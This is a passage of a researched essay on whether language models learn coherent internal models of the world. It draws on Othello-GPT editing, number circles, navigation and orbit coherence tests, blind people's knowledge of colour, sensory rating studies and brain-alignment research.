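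Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states, with an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which left 0.02 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar.

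### What an edit leaves open

Editing is stronger evidence than probing because a probe can find a representation of the board that the rest of the network doesn't use, whereas editing such a representation would not change the moves. A random disturbance might have changed the moves, but not to the ones that are legal on a particular new board. The experiments also meet the requirement of Shea's functional account, since the model uses the match between its states and the board to make successful predictions.

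It is harder to say what the edited states are about. A program generated the games Othello-GPT learned from, so no one ever placed a disc. If the records looked the same, the states could equally describe a game in which players put hats on numbered chairs and trapped hats change owners. An edit would have the same effect in either case, so it can't show which game the states describe. It does show that the states stand for who owns each square, and not merely for which tokens often follow which. Newman's problem remains, but only for worlds that share all the rules connecting the squares.

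The edit also does not show that the board explains everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it works out the complete board. It may use a shortcut when few empty squares are left. Edits still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and something else. Later studies have also questioned whether such structures are coherent.

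Ordinary text has few rules as strict as Othello's, and the early interventions in ordinary language models were much cruder than those in the Othello model. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama 2 whose activity varied with the location or date of the thing named. Fixing one date neuron's activity at different levels changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a well-known song, film or book came out.

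They also switched off individual neurons and listed the predictions that worsened most. In a phrase calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, switching off one location neuron cut the probability the model gave to the final word, "Europe", to about a seventh of its former value. Switching off the date neurons mostly worsened predictions in the titles of albums and songs. The model may use the date to work out which album a text refers to, or the neurons may respond to something narrower, such as 1990s pop music.

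### Circles and clocks

More recent experiments examine the shape of a structure and how a model calculates with it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent the days of the week as points on one circle and the months as points on another. A circle is the right shape because Sunday leads back to Monday. The paper tests the models with 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. The small model GPT-2 has accurate circles but gets almost all the questions wrong, so it can't use the circles, at least for this purpose.

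Numbers have a more elaborate shape. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), three mid-sized models place them on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several sizes. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number *a* has the position

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

and adding *b* means turning by a further b/T of a full circle, as on a clock face. Take 27 + 46. On a circle of ten, 27 is seven-tenths of the way round. Turning a further six-tenths passes the top and stops at three-tenths, so the answer ends in 3. On a circle of a hundred, the sum stops at 73, but 72 and 74 are only 3.6 degrees away and a slightly noisy network could confuse them. On the circle of ten, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. The coarse circle gives the approximate size of the answer and the other one gives its last digit. The paper suggests that models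 use circles for this reason, much as people add with decimal digits and not with a slide rule.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B calculates the month six months after August with the same mechanism it uses to add ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which it then has to turn into February. The months do lie on a circle when the model first reads them, but it doesn't find the answer by turning halfway round that circle. The addition mechanism has its own circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, but never every 12. The model handles weekdays and hours in the same way.

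So a researcher could find the circle of months, show that it matches the calendar perfectly, and still be wrong about how the model answers questions about the calendar. The mathematician David Bachman, writing as profbachman in *LLMs think in circles*, explains that the same neurons add both numbers and months. Their activity therefore seems to represent quantities in general, and other parts of the model must keep track of whether it is counting months or hours.

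Bachman also answers the suspicion that these shapes exist only because of how researchers chose to connect the points. Researchers at the company Goodfire have moved hidden states along such a curve, and the model's answers changed as the curve predicted. In some cases, following the curve also controlled the model better than pushing its states in a straight line. Some of the shapes are therefore part of how the model works. For arithmetic, this also nearly settles what the shapes represent, since a mechanism that adds reliably can hardly represent anything but numbers. The evidence is weaker for cities, because a model could use a consistent map that was wrong.

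### Whether a model needs a picture of the world

Barenholtz's view is more radical than his experiments require. In a May 2026 essay, *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, he argues that a language model gives each word an address defined only by its relations to other words, and that there is "no content at the address". His December 2026 essay, *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, extends the argument to people. According to its introduction, a language model stores no facts and no model of the world, but only writes one word at a time and feeds each back to produce the next. He thinks the brain works in a similar way.

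In the December essay, Barenholtz mentions both the latitude probes and Othello-GPT, and asks why a system would build an internal representation of the world at all. Barenholtz argues that if the input contains enough information to reconstruct the world, the system could act on that information directly. The essay quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that "the world is its own best model" and that the trick is to sense it often enough.

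Barenholtz's technical paper doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In it, he says that he isn't claiming language models lack internal models of the world, and that evidence from static vectors can't address experiments in which editing a model's internal state changes its output. Those experiments are the best evidence against the essay's position.

Brooks's advice also suits a robot better than a language model. A robot can look at its surroundings again, but Othello-GPT can't look at a board. It has only the list of moves so far, and to find the legal next moves it has to work out who owns the squares. Calculating the board once helps it judge all the possible next moves, so an internal representation of the board saves work. The shortcuts late in the game do suggest that a network will skip part of that calculation when it can, as Barenholtz would expect.

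Purely relational addresses aren't evidence against a model of the world either. The positions on an untitled street plan are also purely relational, and they can still match a city. Phillip Hart, a reader of the May essay, replied that people built the structures in language while using words to refer to things. Structuralists appeal to this causal history.

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a model of the world. The December essay contrasts producing one word at a time with consulting a stored simulation. Othello-GPT produces one move at a time, feeds each back in, and works out the board afresh from the list of moves for each prediction, without a stored board to consult. It therefore fits Barenholtz's description of how language models work, yet researchers can read and edit its representation of the board.

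## Testing whether a model's picture of the world is coherent

The editing experiments showed that Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it to choose moves. They didn't show how accurate and consistent such a record is, and a model's success at prediction doesn't show this either.

Suppose a driver has learned a town from the trips people usually make there. People make 1,000 trips a day, each with 20 turns. The driver's picture of the town is right except that he thinks Mill Lane leads to the station, when it actually leads to the hospital. Because only two trips a day use Mill Lane, and each goes wrong at one turn, his directions are right at 19,998 of the 20,000 turns, or 99.99%. Then the council closes a bridge that 400 of the trips cross, and those trips have to use Mill Lane instead. About 40% of all trips now fail, although the driver's picture of the town hasn't changed.

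Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a more extreme example. They describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. In more than 99% of possible positions no column is full, so a program that ignored the board and picked a column at random would make a legal move. A model can therefore be nearly always right about which moves are legal and still have recovered almost none of the game. They also prove that a model that never makes an error about legal moves must have recovered the game completely.

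### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues' tests rely on an old result about formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street network or a board game. For any two different states, some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other, but that sequence may be long. Two street corners might both allow a left turn and a right turn, and differ only because one of the routes runs into the river three blocks later. A test that checks only the next turn can't detect that a model has confused the two corners.

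The compression test compares two partial routes that have reached the same corner and have the same destination. Any valid way to continue one is also valid for the other, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. The pair counts as a failure if the model allows any continuation after one route but not the other.

The distinction test takes two routes that end in different states and lists the shortest continuations that are possible from one state but not from the other. Suppose the list has ten continuations, and the model treats five continuations as possible from only one of the states, but just two of those five are on the list. Its recall is 2/10, the share of the real differences that it finds. Its precision is 2/5, the share of the differences it draws that are real.

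A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the researchers had to decide which ones count as allowed. They required each turn to have a probability above 1%, and also tried other rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticizes the sensitivity of such thresholds and proposes a method without them.

### Manhattan without a map

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained only on directions through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes through a network of 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest when the researchers varied street lengths, as traffic might, and a third from random walks.

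| Training routes | Number of routes | Probe finds current corner | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with varied lengths | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, though it had never seen a map. A probe could also read the taxi's current corner from the model's hidden states. By the standards of most earlier studies, the model had learned Manhattan's street layout, but it treated two routes to the same place as equivalent only a tenth of the time.

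To map the city that the directions implied, the researchers kept Manhattan's real intersections and had a program add a street whenever a model gave a route that the real streets didn't allow. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. The researchers then took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate as the model's. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just random slips. But the impossible streets came from fitting all the directions onto a single map, which the model may not have had.

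In a practical test, the researchers forced the model to take detours. At each step, with a certain probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue from there. For the model trained on shortest routes, a 1% chance of a detour at each step cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and a 10% chance cut it to 8%. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so a 1% chance at each step would put a detour into roughly a third of trips. Nearly a third of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

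MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were random, and 74% of the time when three-quarters were. Vafa told MIT that random play exposes a model to moves that a champion would never make. Random routes should likewise expose a model to streets that no sensible driver would take. The model trained on random routes also saw far more routes than the others, but quantity alone doesn't explain its success. The model trained on varied shortest routes saw ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes and had many more parameters, yet it coped no better with detours.

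Othello gave a similar result. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers altered its moves, while a model trained on computer-generated games did well. Training on sequences can therefore produce a fairly coherent picture if the sequences are varied enough. This matters for language models because people write about some subjects in many different ways and about others only in the usual ones.

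### Maps in people's heads

People's mental maps are inconsistent too. People misplace single cities, as with San Diego and Reno, and they also hold beliefs about places that no flat map could satisfy. In 1983, the psychologists Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked people to judge the angles at which familiar streets meet. Their estimates were skewed towards right angles, so the estimates for the three corners of a triangle of streets added up to more than 180 degrees. In a 2017 experiment, William Warren and colleagues had people explore a virtual maze with "wormholes" that moved them to another part of the maze. People learned to find their way around and seemed not to notice that the layout was impossible.

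These people had some knowledge of the place even though their picture of its layout was impossible, so the human evidence counts against treating incoherence as proof that a model has learned only surface patterns. The taxi model's failures with detours are still a weakness, since most people who find a road closed still reach their destination. But people can look around, while a taxi model that lost track of its position had no street signs to correct it. A fairer comparison would be someone planning a route aloud with their eyes shut while another person kept changing the turns.

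### Orbits without gravity

A street map only has to distinguish places and connect them correctly. In physics, researchers can also ask whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying laws. Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved that way. Newton's law of gravitation explained Kepler's ellipses and applied to problems that Kepler's laws didn't cover.

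Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million sequences of planetary orbits and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, on solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then tested its inductive bias, which is what a learner assumes when the data leave a question open. Suppose a one-kilogram weight stretches a spring by two centimetres and a two-kilogram weight stretches it by four. Most people would guess six centimetres for three kilograms, although infinitely many curves pass through the two measurements. Their guess depends on what they already assume about springs. Similarly, a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need very few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on masses, positions and velocities.

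The researchers made up 100 such quantities and trained a separate copy of the model on 100 examples of each. The copies often made similar guesses for orbits in very different states and different guesses for orbits in nearly the same state. The researchers also tried a quantity that physicists care about, the force between a planet and its sun:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After further training on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, the model still predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

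For a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. When a simple method made the predictions from the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

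The strange formulas aren't laws that anyone found inside the model. The program that produced them always returns some formula, and it could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. The better evidence is that the model's predictions were poor and followed no common rule. Missing information about mass can't easily explain this. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so in this larger test the researchers gave the model two true force values from each system, within which only the distance changed.

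Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict Othello moves and trained them further to produce the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones. The models seemed to have recovered as much of the board as they needed to predict moves.

In another Othello test, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a transformer on 100 labelled lists of moves. They then checked whether it gave the same label to different lists that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as one that started from random parameters, which scored 0.71. Learning to predict moves did help when the researchers trained both kinds of transformer to say which player had more discs. The one that had learned the moves was right 95.6% of the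 time, compared with 75.4% for the other, so its picture of the board was useful even though it was incomplete.

### Kepler's picture and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the orbit model's failure to how its input represented positions. The 2025 study had divided each axis into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own token. Each token started with a random vector, so the model initially had no information about which strips were adjacent. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model's token vectors for the coordinates, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model can't calculate the pull of gravity without an accurate distance to the sun.

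They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the training data to teach the models to recover from errors. What the models learned depended on how much of the past they could use:

| Earlier positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
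| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions show where a planet would go next if it kept moving in a straight line. Gravity causes the difference between that point and where the planet actually goes, so a model given only two positions has to compute the pull. A model given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. This second model also predicts better over long stretches, because noise affects it less.

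A model can therefore lack Newton's law because another accurate picture suits its task better. An ellipse accurately describes an orbit, but Vafa and colleagues were looking for a different description. Liu and colleagues still agree with them that good prediction isn't enough for a world model, and they expect a model that has only ellipses to fail on motion unlike anything in its training data. Their evidence, from probes in a simplified version of the task, shows that the models encode force. It doesn't show that the models would use force to learn something new, which the original model failed to do.

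### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even a network whose outputs are all correct may have a badly organised picture of the world. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that standard training tends to produce such networks, with what they call "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms for the same idea, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other, so that changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the leaves in the background. The paper compares such a network to a program full of copy-pasted code.

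Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. The network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network can do. Researchers can also display each neuron's activity as a picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred these networks by choosing the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and the site altered the networks behind those pictures to produce the next generation. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it random parameters and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull.

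The two skulls look identical. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons deal with features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single connection can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a connection distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues think this difference comes from the order in which the networks learned. The bred skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, and later generations inherited the symmetry.

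The two networks give the same colour at every point, so no test of their answers could distinguish them. This makes it hard to judge a model's internal picture by its performance. The skulls are much weaker as evidence about language models. A network that has to draw only one skull gains nothing from being able to draw others, whereas the visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing among altered copies, which probably favoured networks that changed in attractive ways. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on very many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, and that the design of modern models may already help.

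Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence from language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave a total of ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got such sums right with every kind of object. Kumar and colleagues say it seems to have unified its counting, but they also point out that it could have kept its separate mechanisms and learned enough of them to cover every case.

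Experiments inside models can help decide between these explanations. Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism to add numbers, months and hours, which is the opposite of fracture. But in a 2024 analysis cited by Kumar and colleagues, jylin04 and colleagues found a collection of narrow rules in Othello-GPT. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. Models may well have unified some skills and not others.

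### Tests of larger models

The taxi and orbit models are small and specialised. Their training data contained only compass directions or coordinates, while a general language model's also includes guidebooks, physics textbooks and people's accounts of getting lost. A general model could use one kind of text to fill gaps in another, so we can't assume it would fail in the same way.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested general models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it should have allowed the same further clues after each, but it did so only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53% of the time. The models could evidently solve a puzzle with complete clues without consistently tracking which arrangements were still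 possible.

The 2025 study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the true force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt described the orbit but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, though the formulas that fitted them were simpler than those fitted to the specialised model's predictions. Vafa told MIT in *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that "there seems to be a long way to go" even for basic mechanics. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in all three models' training data, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied to an unlabelled column of numbers. More capable models have since replaced all three, and a test this small is not strong evidence about language models in general.

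Work from 2026 has looked more at worlds that language models simulate or write down. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that predict in text what an action will do, warns that accuracy over one step doesn't guarantee accuracy over many, because errors build up. One measure is the share of plans that succeed in the real environment, among those that succeed in the simulated one. That share stays high in structured settings but falls in open-ended ones unless researchers use techniques to anchor the simulation.

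*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five language models write explicit, runnable models of games and of more open-ended situations. Only 28 of the 134 valid game models matched the reference exactly. The main error was extra structure. For example, one game model included bids that the grading rules excluded. In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models instead left out most of the structure the researchers expected.

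These figures probably exaggerate how often the models were wrong. When all five disagreed with the reference on the same game, the likely reason was that the description allowed several reasonable versions. A written model may also differ from what the language model uses internally, so the language model might keep track of a game better or worse than its written version suggests. The compression and distinction tests come closer to the internal picture because they compare a model's own continuations, but Vafa and colleagues' results from these tests on general language models date from GPT-4's generation.

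## Comparisons with people and their senses

Researchers can check a model's map of Manhattan against the streets, but they have to ask people how similar orange looks to red, or how strongly the word "flower" suggests a smell. A language model has to learn such things from words. People blind from birth are in a partly similar position with colour, because no other sense detects it and most of what they know about it comes from what others say.

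### What blind people know about appearance

Blind people can learn more about colour than John Locke expected. He thought that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" for a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites evidence that blind children know only eyes can detect colour, and that blind adults know orange is closer to red than to blue.

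In their own study, they asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They compared how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put pigs with flamingos, for example, because both are pink. The blind participants made no such piles, and they agreed with each other about colour hardly more than they agreed with the sighted participants.

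The sighted participants described colour in the fewest and most consistent words, so colour should have been the easiest of the three for blind people if they mainly remembered descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people instead largely infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

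In replies to the study, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan defended word statistics as a source of visual knowledge, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and argued that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. One difficulty is that people seldom mention a colour everyone expects. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, report that some smaller language models answer "green" for bananas, apparently because writers name unusual colours more often than typical ones. GPT-4 gives the expected colours, even for aardvarks and axolotls, so a large enough model can overcome at least some of this bias.

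Blind people may not know an object's colour but still understand what the colour is for. In a 2021 study that Rosen describes in *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to answer "red" for a stop sign. But according to Hauptman and colleagues, both groups thought two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars were.

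Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Blind participants often gave reasons for their answers, such as that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 has never seen an instruction manual, but it began its explanation for that object with "Most I've seen", as sighted people do when they write about manuals.

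Blind people can touch feathers and hear birds, so their knowledge is an imperfect test of what can be learned from words alone. They also learn from far less language than a model needs.

### Newly sighted children

In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked Locke whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise the shapes on first seeing them. MIT News describes how Pawan Sinha and his colleagues tried to answer this question. Sinha founded a project in India that restores sight to children with treatable blindness.

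Researchers tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within 48 hours of eye surgery. Each patient examined a toy shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. Patients were right 98% of the time when they used touch for both steps and 92% when they used sight for both. When they felt the first shape and then had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers later retested three of the patients with new shapes, one after five days, and all three had improved without any training.

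So the patients could tell the shapes apart by either sense before they could connect the two. Their new sight may not yet have given them three-dimensional shapes to compare with what they felt. The study also does not show whether they had to see and feel the same objects together to learn the connection. They might have matched the two senses from separate experiences, as the unlabelled matching methods do with pictures and captions.

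### Judging tones and colours from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate how similar pairs of sensations are. The models received text descriptions of the sensations, such as the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. Each prompt included three examples of human ratings. The researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair and compared the averages with people's judgements.

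| What the pairs differed in | Number of items | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 sounds | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 |

The result for consonants is better than it looks, because the average ratings of one half of the human participants correlated at only 0.46 with those of the other half. The models also rated notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together, as Western listeners do.

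People's ratings for four of the six sets were already in the scientific literature and could have been in the models' training data, but the pitch and consonant ratings were new. Even for pitch, a model wouldn't need anything like the experience of hearing to match people's ratings, because books on music explain that notes an octave apart, one with double the frequency of the other, sound alike. GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings.

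Marjieh and colleagues also had people and models name 330 colours in English or Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue and light blue, and GPT-4 used both when it answered in Russian. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so the model had learned where speakers of each language place the boundaries between colours.

### Words for smelling and kicking

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of words. The researchers took about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate them under the same instructions. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six covered how much people experience the thing through each sense, including sensations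 inside the body, and five covered how much they experience it by moving a body part, such as the foot or hand.

For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model's ratings resembled individual people's ratings as closely as those people's ratings resembled each other. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 cases for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The six cases for the senses and movement all came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, training on more text about movement should bring models' ratings closer to people's.

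GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people's ratings link most closely to vision. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

Marjieh and colleagues found no such pattern. GPT-4's advantage over the other two models was about 0.15 for colour but 0.16 for pitch and taste, which pictures shouldn't help with. They attribute the gain to better training on text. Neither study can isolate the effect of images, because the models differ in other ways, and OpenAI and Google have published few details of their training. Researchers also disagree on how to classify GPT-4. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they tested as trained only on text, but a model that accepts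 only text could still have trained on images. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 gave more human-like ratings than the later GPT-4o, which handles images and sound.

A model that rates the sensory qualities of words poorly may still have the information it needs to rate them well. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings and tested it on 1,572 words. The correlation between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The training added only text and numbers, not a new sense, so the model may have learned to use information it already had. It may also have learned the habits of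 the people who rate words. Training on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form improved the ratings much less, which counts against a general improvement in how the model handles words about the senses.

### Asking a text model to see

The wording of a prompt can also affect how closely a text model's hidden states resemble those of an image network. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked Qwen3 models, trained only on text, to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. They let each model write 128 tokens and averaged its hidden states over that passage. They measured how much the nearest neighbours of these averaged states overlapped with those in the image network DINOv2 and, using captions of recordings, with those in a network trained only on sound. For the largest model, "see" increased the overlap with the image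 network and reduced it with the sound network, while "hear" had the opposite effect.

One caption named a Thai-style fried rice dish, nasi goreng Pattaya. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. With the cue "see", the model described the rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

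Adding ten random visual words to each caption reduced the overlap, and so did removing the sensory words from what the model had written. The cue also failed when the model only read the caption without writing anything. It therefore seems to work by making the model write a more visual caption for itself, which fits Huh and colleagues' finding that detailed captions increase similarity. Because the model never receives the photograph, the added detail can only be what such a dish usually looks like, so "perceive" is too strong a word. The practical gain was also small. Asking a model to imagine the scene raised its score on 2,334 yes-or-no questions about captioned pictures from 64.8% to 67.1%.

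### Comparisons with brain recordings

Researchers can use brain recordings to compare models with people without asking for ratings. People read, listen to stories or look at pictures in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. Researchers give a model the same material, fit a linear map from its hidden states to the recordings, and score the model by how well the map predicts the recordings.

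In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used this method. They reasoned that if models are converging on reality and brains represent reality too, better models should resemble brains more. Several studies did find that larger models predict brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a linear map more numbers to work with, whatever the model has learned. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions, although more training kept improving text prediction.

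López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This seems generous, since the hypothesis predicts that resemblance will keep growing as models improve. In many of the studies, people were also reading or listening to language, so some of the match may come from the words rather than what they describe. In one of the studies, Merlin and Toneva found that some resemblance remained after they accounted for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word.

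Human brains resemble each other more than they resemble the models researchers have compared them with. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used recordings from eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. The method had three steps:

1. For each person, they trained an encoder to turn brain activity into an embedding that stayed nearly the same whenever that person saw the same photograph again.
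2. They rotated the eight sets of embeddings into one shared space, using only photographs that no two people had both seen. The program had to match the sets by their shape.
3. They tested the result on 515 other photographs that everyone had seen.

The closest match in another person's brain was the right photograph 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. When the researchers predicted a person's embeddings from an artificial network, the best of four networks reached 29% with a rotation and 51% with a more flexible linear map, even though both maps were trained on known pairs. The comparison favours the brains somewhat, because the same kind of encoder processed the data from all eight. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the encoder's contribution from that of the brains.

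### When people are the standard

A model that matches listeners' judgements of whether two tones sound alike is right, because that is a fact about listeners, but an animal's size is not a fact about people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, by Kim and colleagues, reports that blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. A dairy cow usually weighs more than a grizzly bear, so a model could become more like sighted people by making the same mistake, at least if size is measured by weight.

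People may also be in the cave. They supply the text that models learn from and the ratings and brain recordings that models are compared with, so a model could match people perfectly by learning their mistakes. Independent measurements are a better check. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which a program used only the chemical features of molecules to predict the words people would use for their smells. It scored 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Words like "citrus" therefore carry some information about molecules, and a model that learned how people use these words could pick up a little of the chemistry.

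Ramidi and Scharp also report that Cichy and colleagues recorded brain responses to 92 pictures of objects and found that people and macaque monkeys grouped the objects in partly similar ways. Monkeys don't read or write captions, so this similarity can't come from human culture. It could still come from eyes and brains inherited from a common ancestor.

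## How models perform when the world can correct them

### Minds behind the fire

Physical things cast the shadows in most retellings of the cave, but human minds cast them in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, a June 2025 essay by Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence. Levine suggested that language models, which learn by a simple method, can do many things that minds do because they observe what minds produce and copy how minds work. Their abilities therefore need not mean that minds learn in the same way. On this view, training on text is "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

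Levine thought this explained why models that learn to predict video had achieved less. A camera records the world with no writer in between, so if prediction were enough to learn how the world works, models should learn more from video than from text. He expanded on this in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Text contains only what somebody thought worth mentioning, whereas someone who points a camera out of a window could try to predict the pedestrians, the traffic or the ice particles in the clouds, and could spend decades on the clouds alone.

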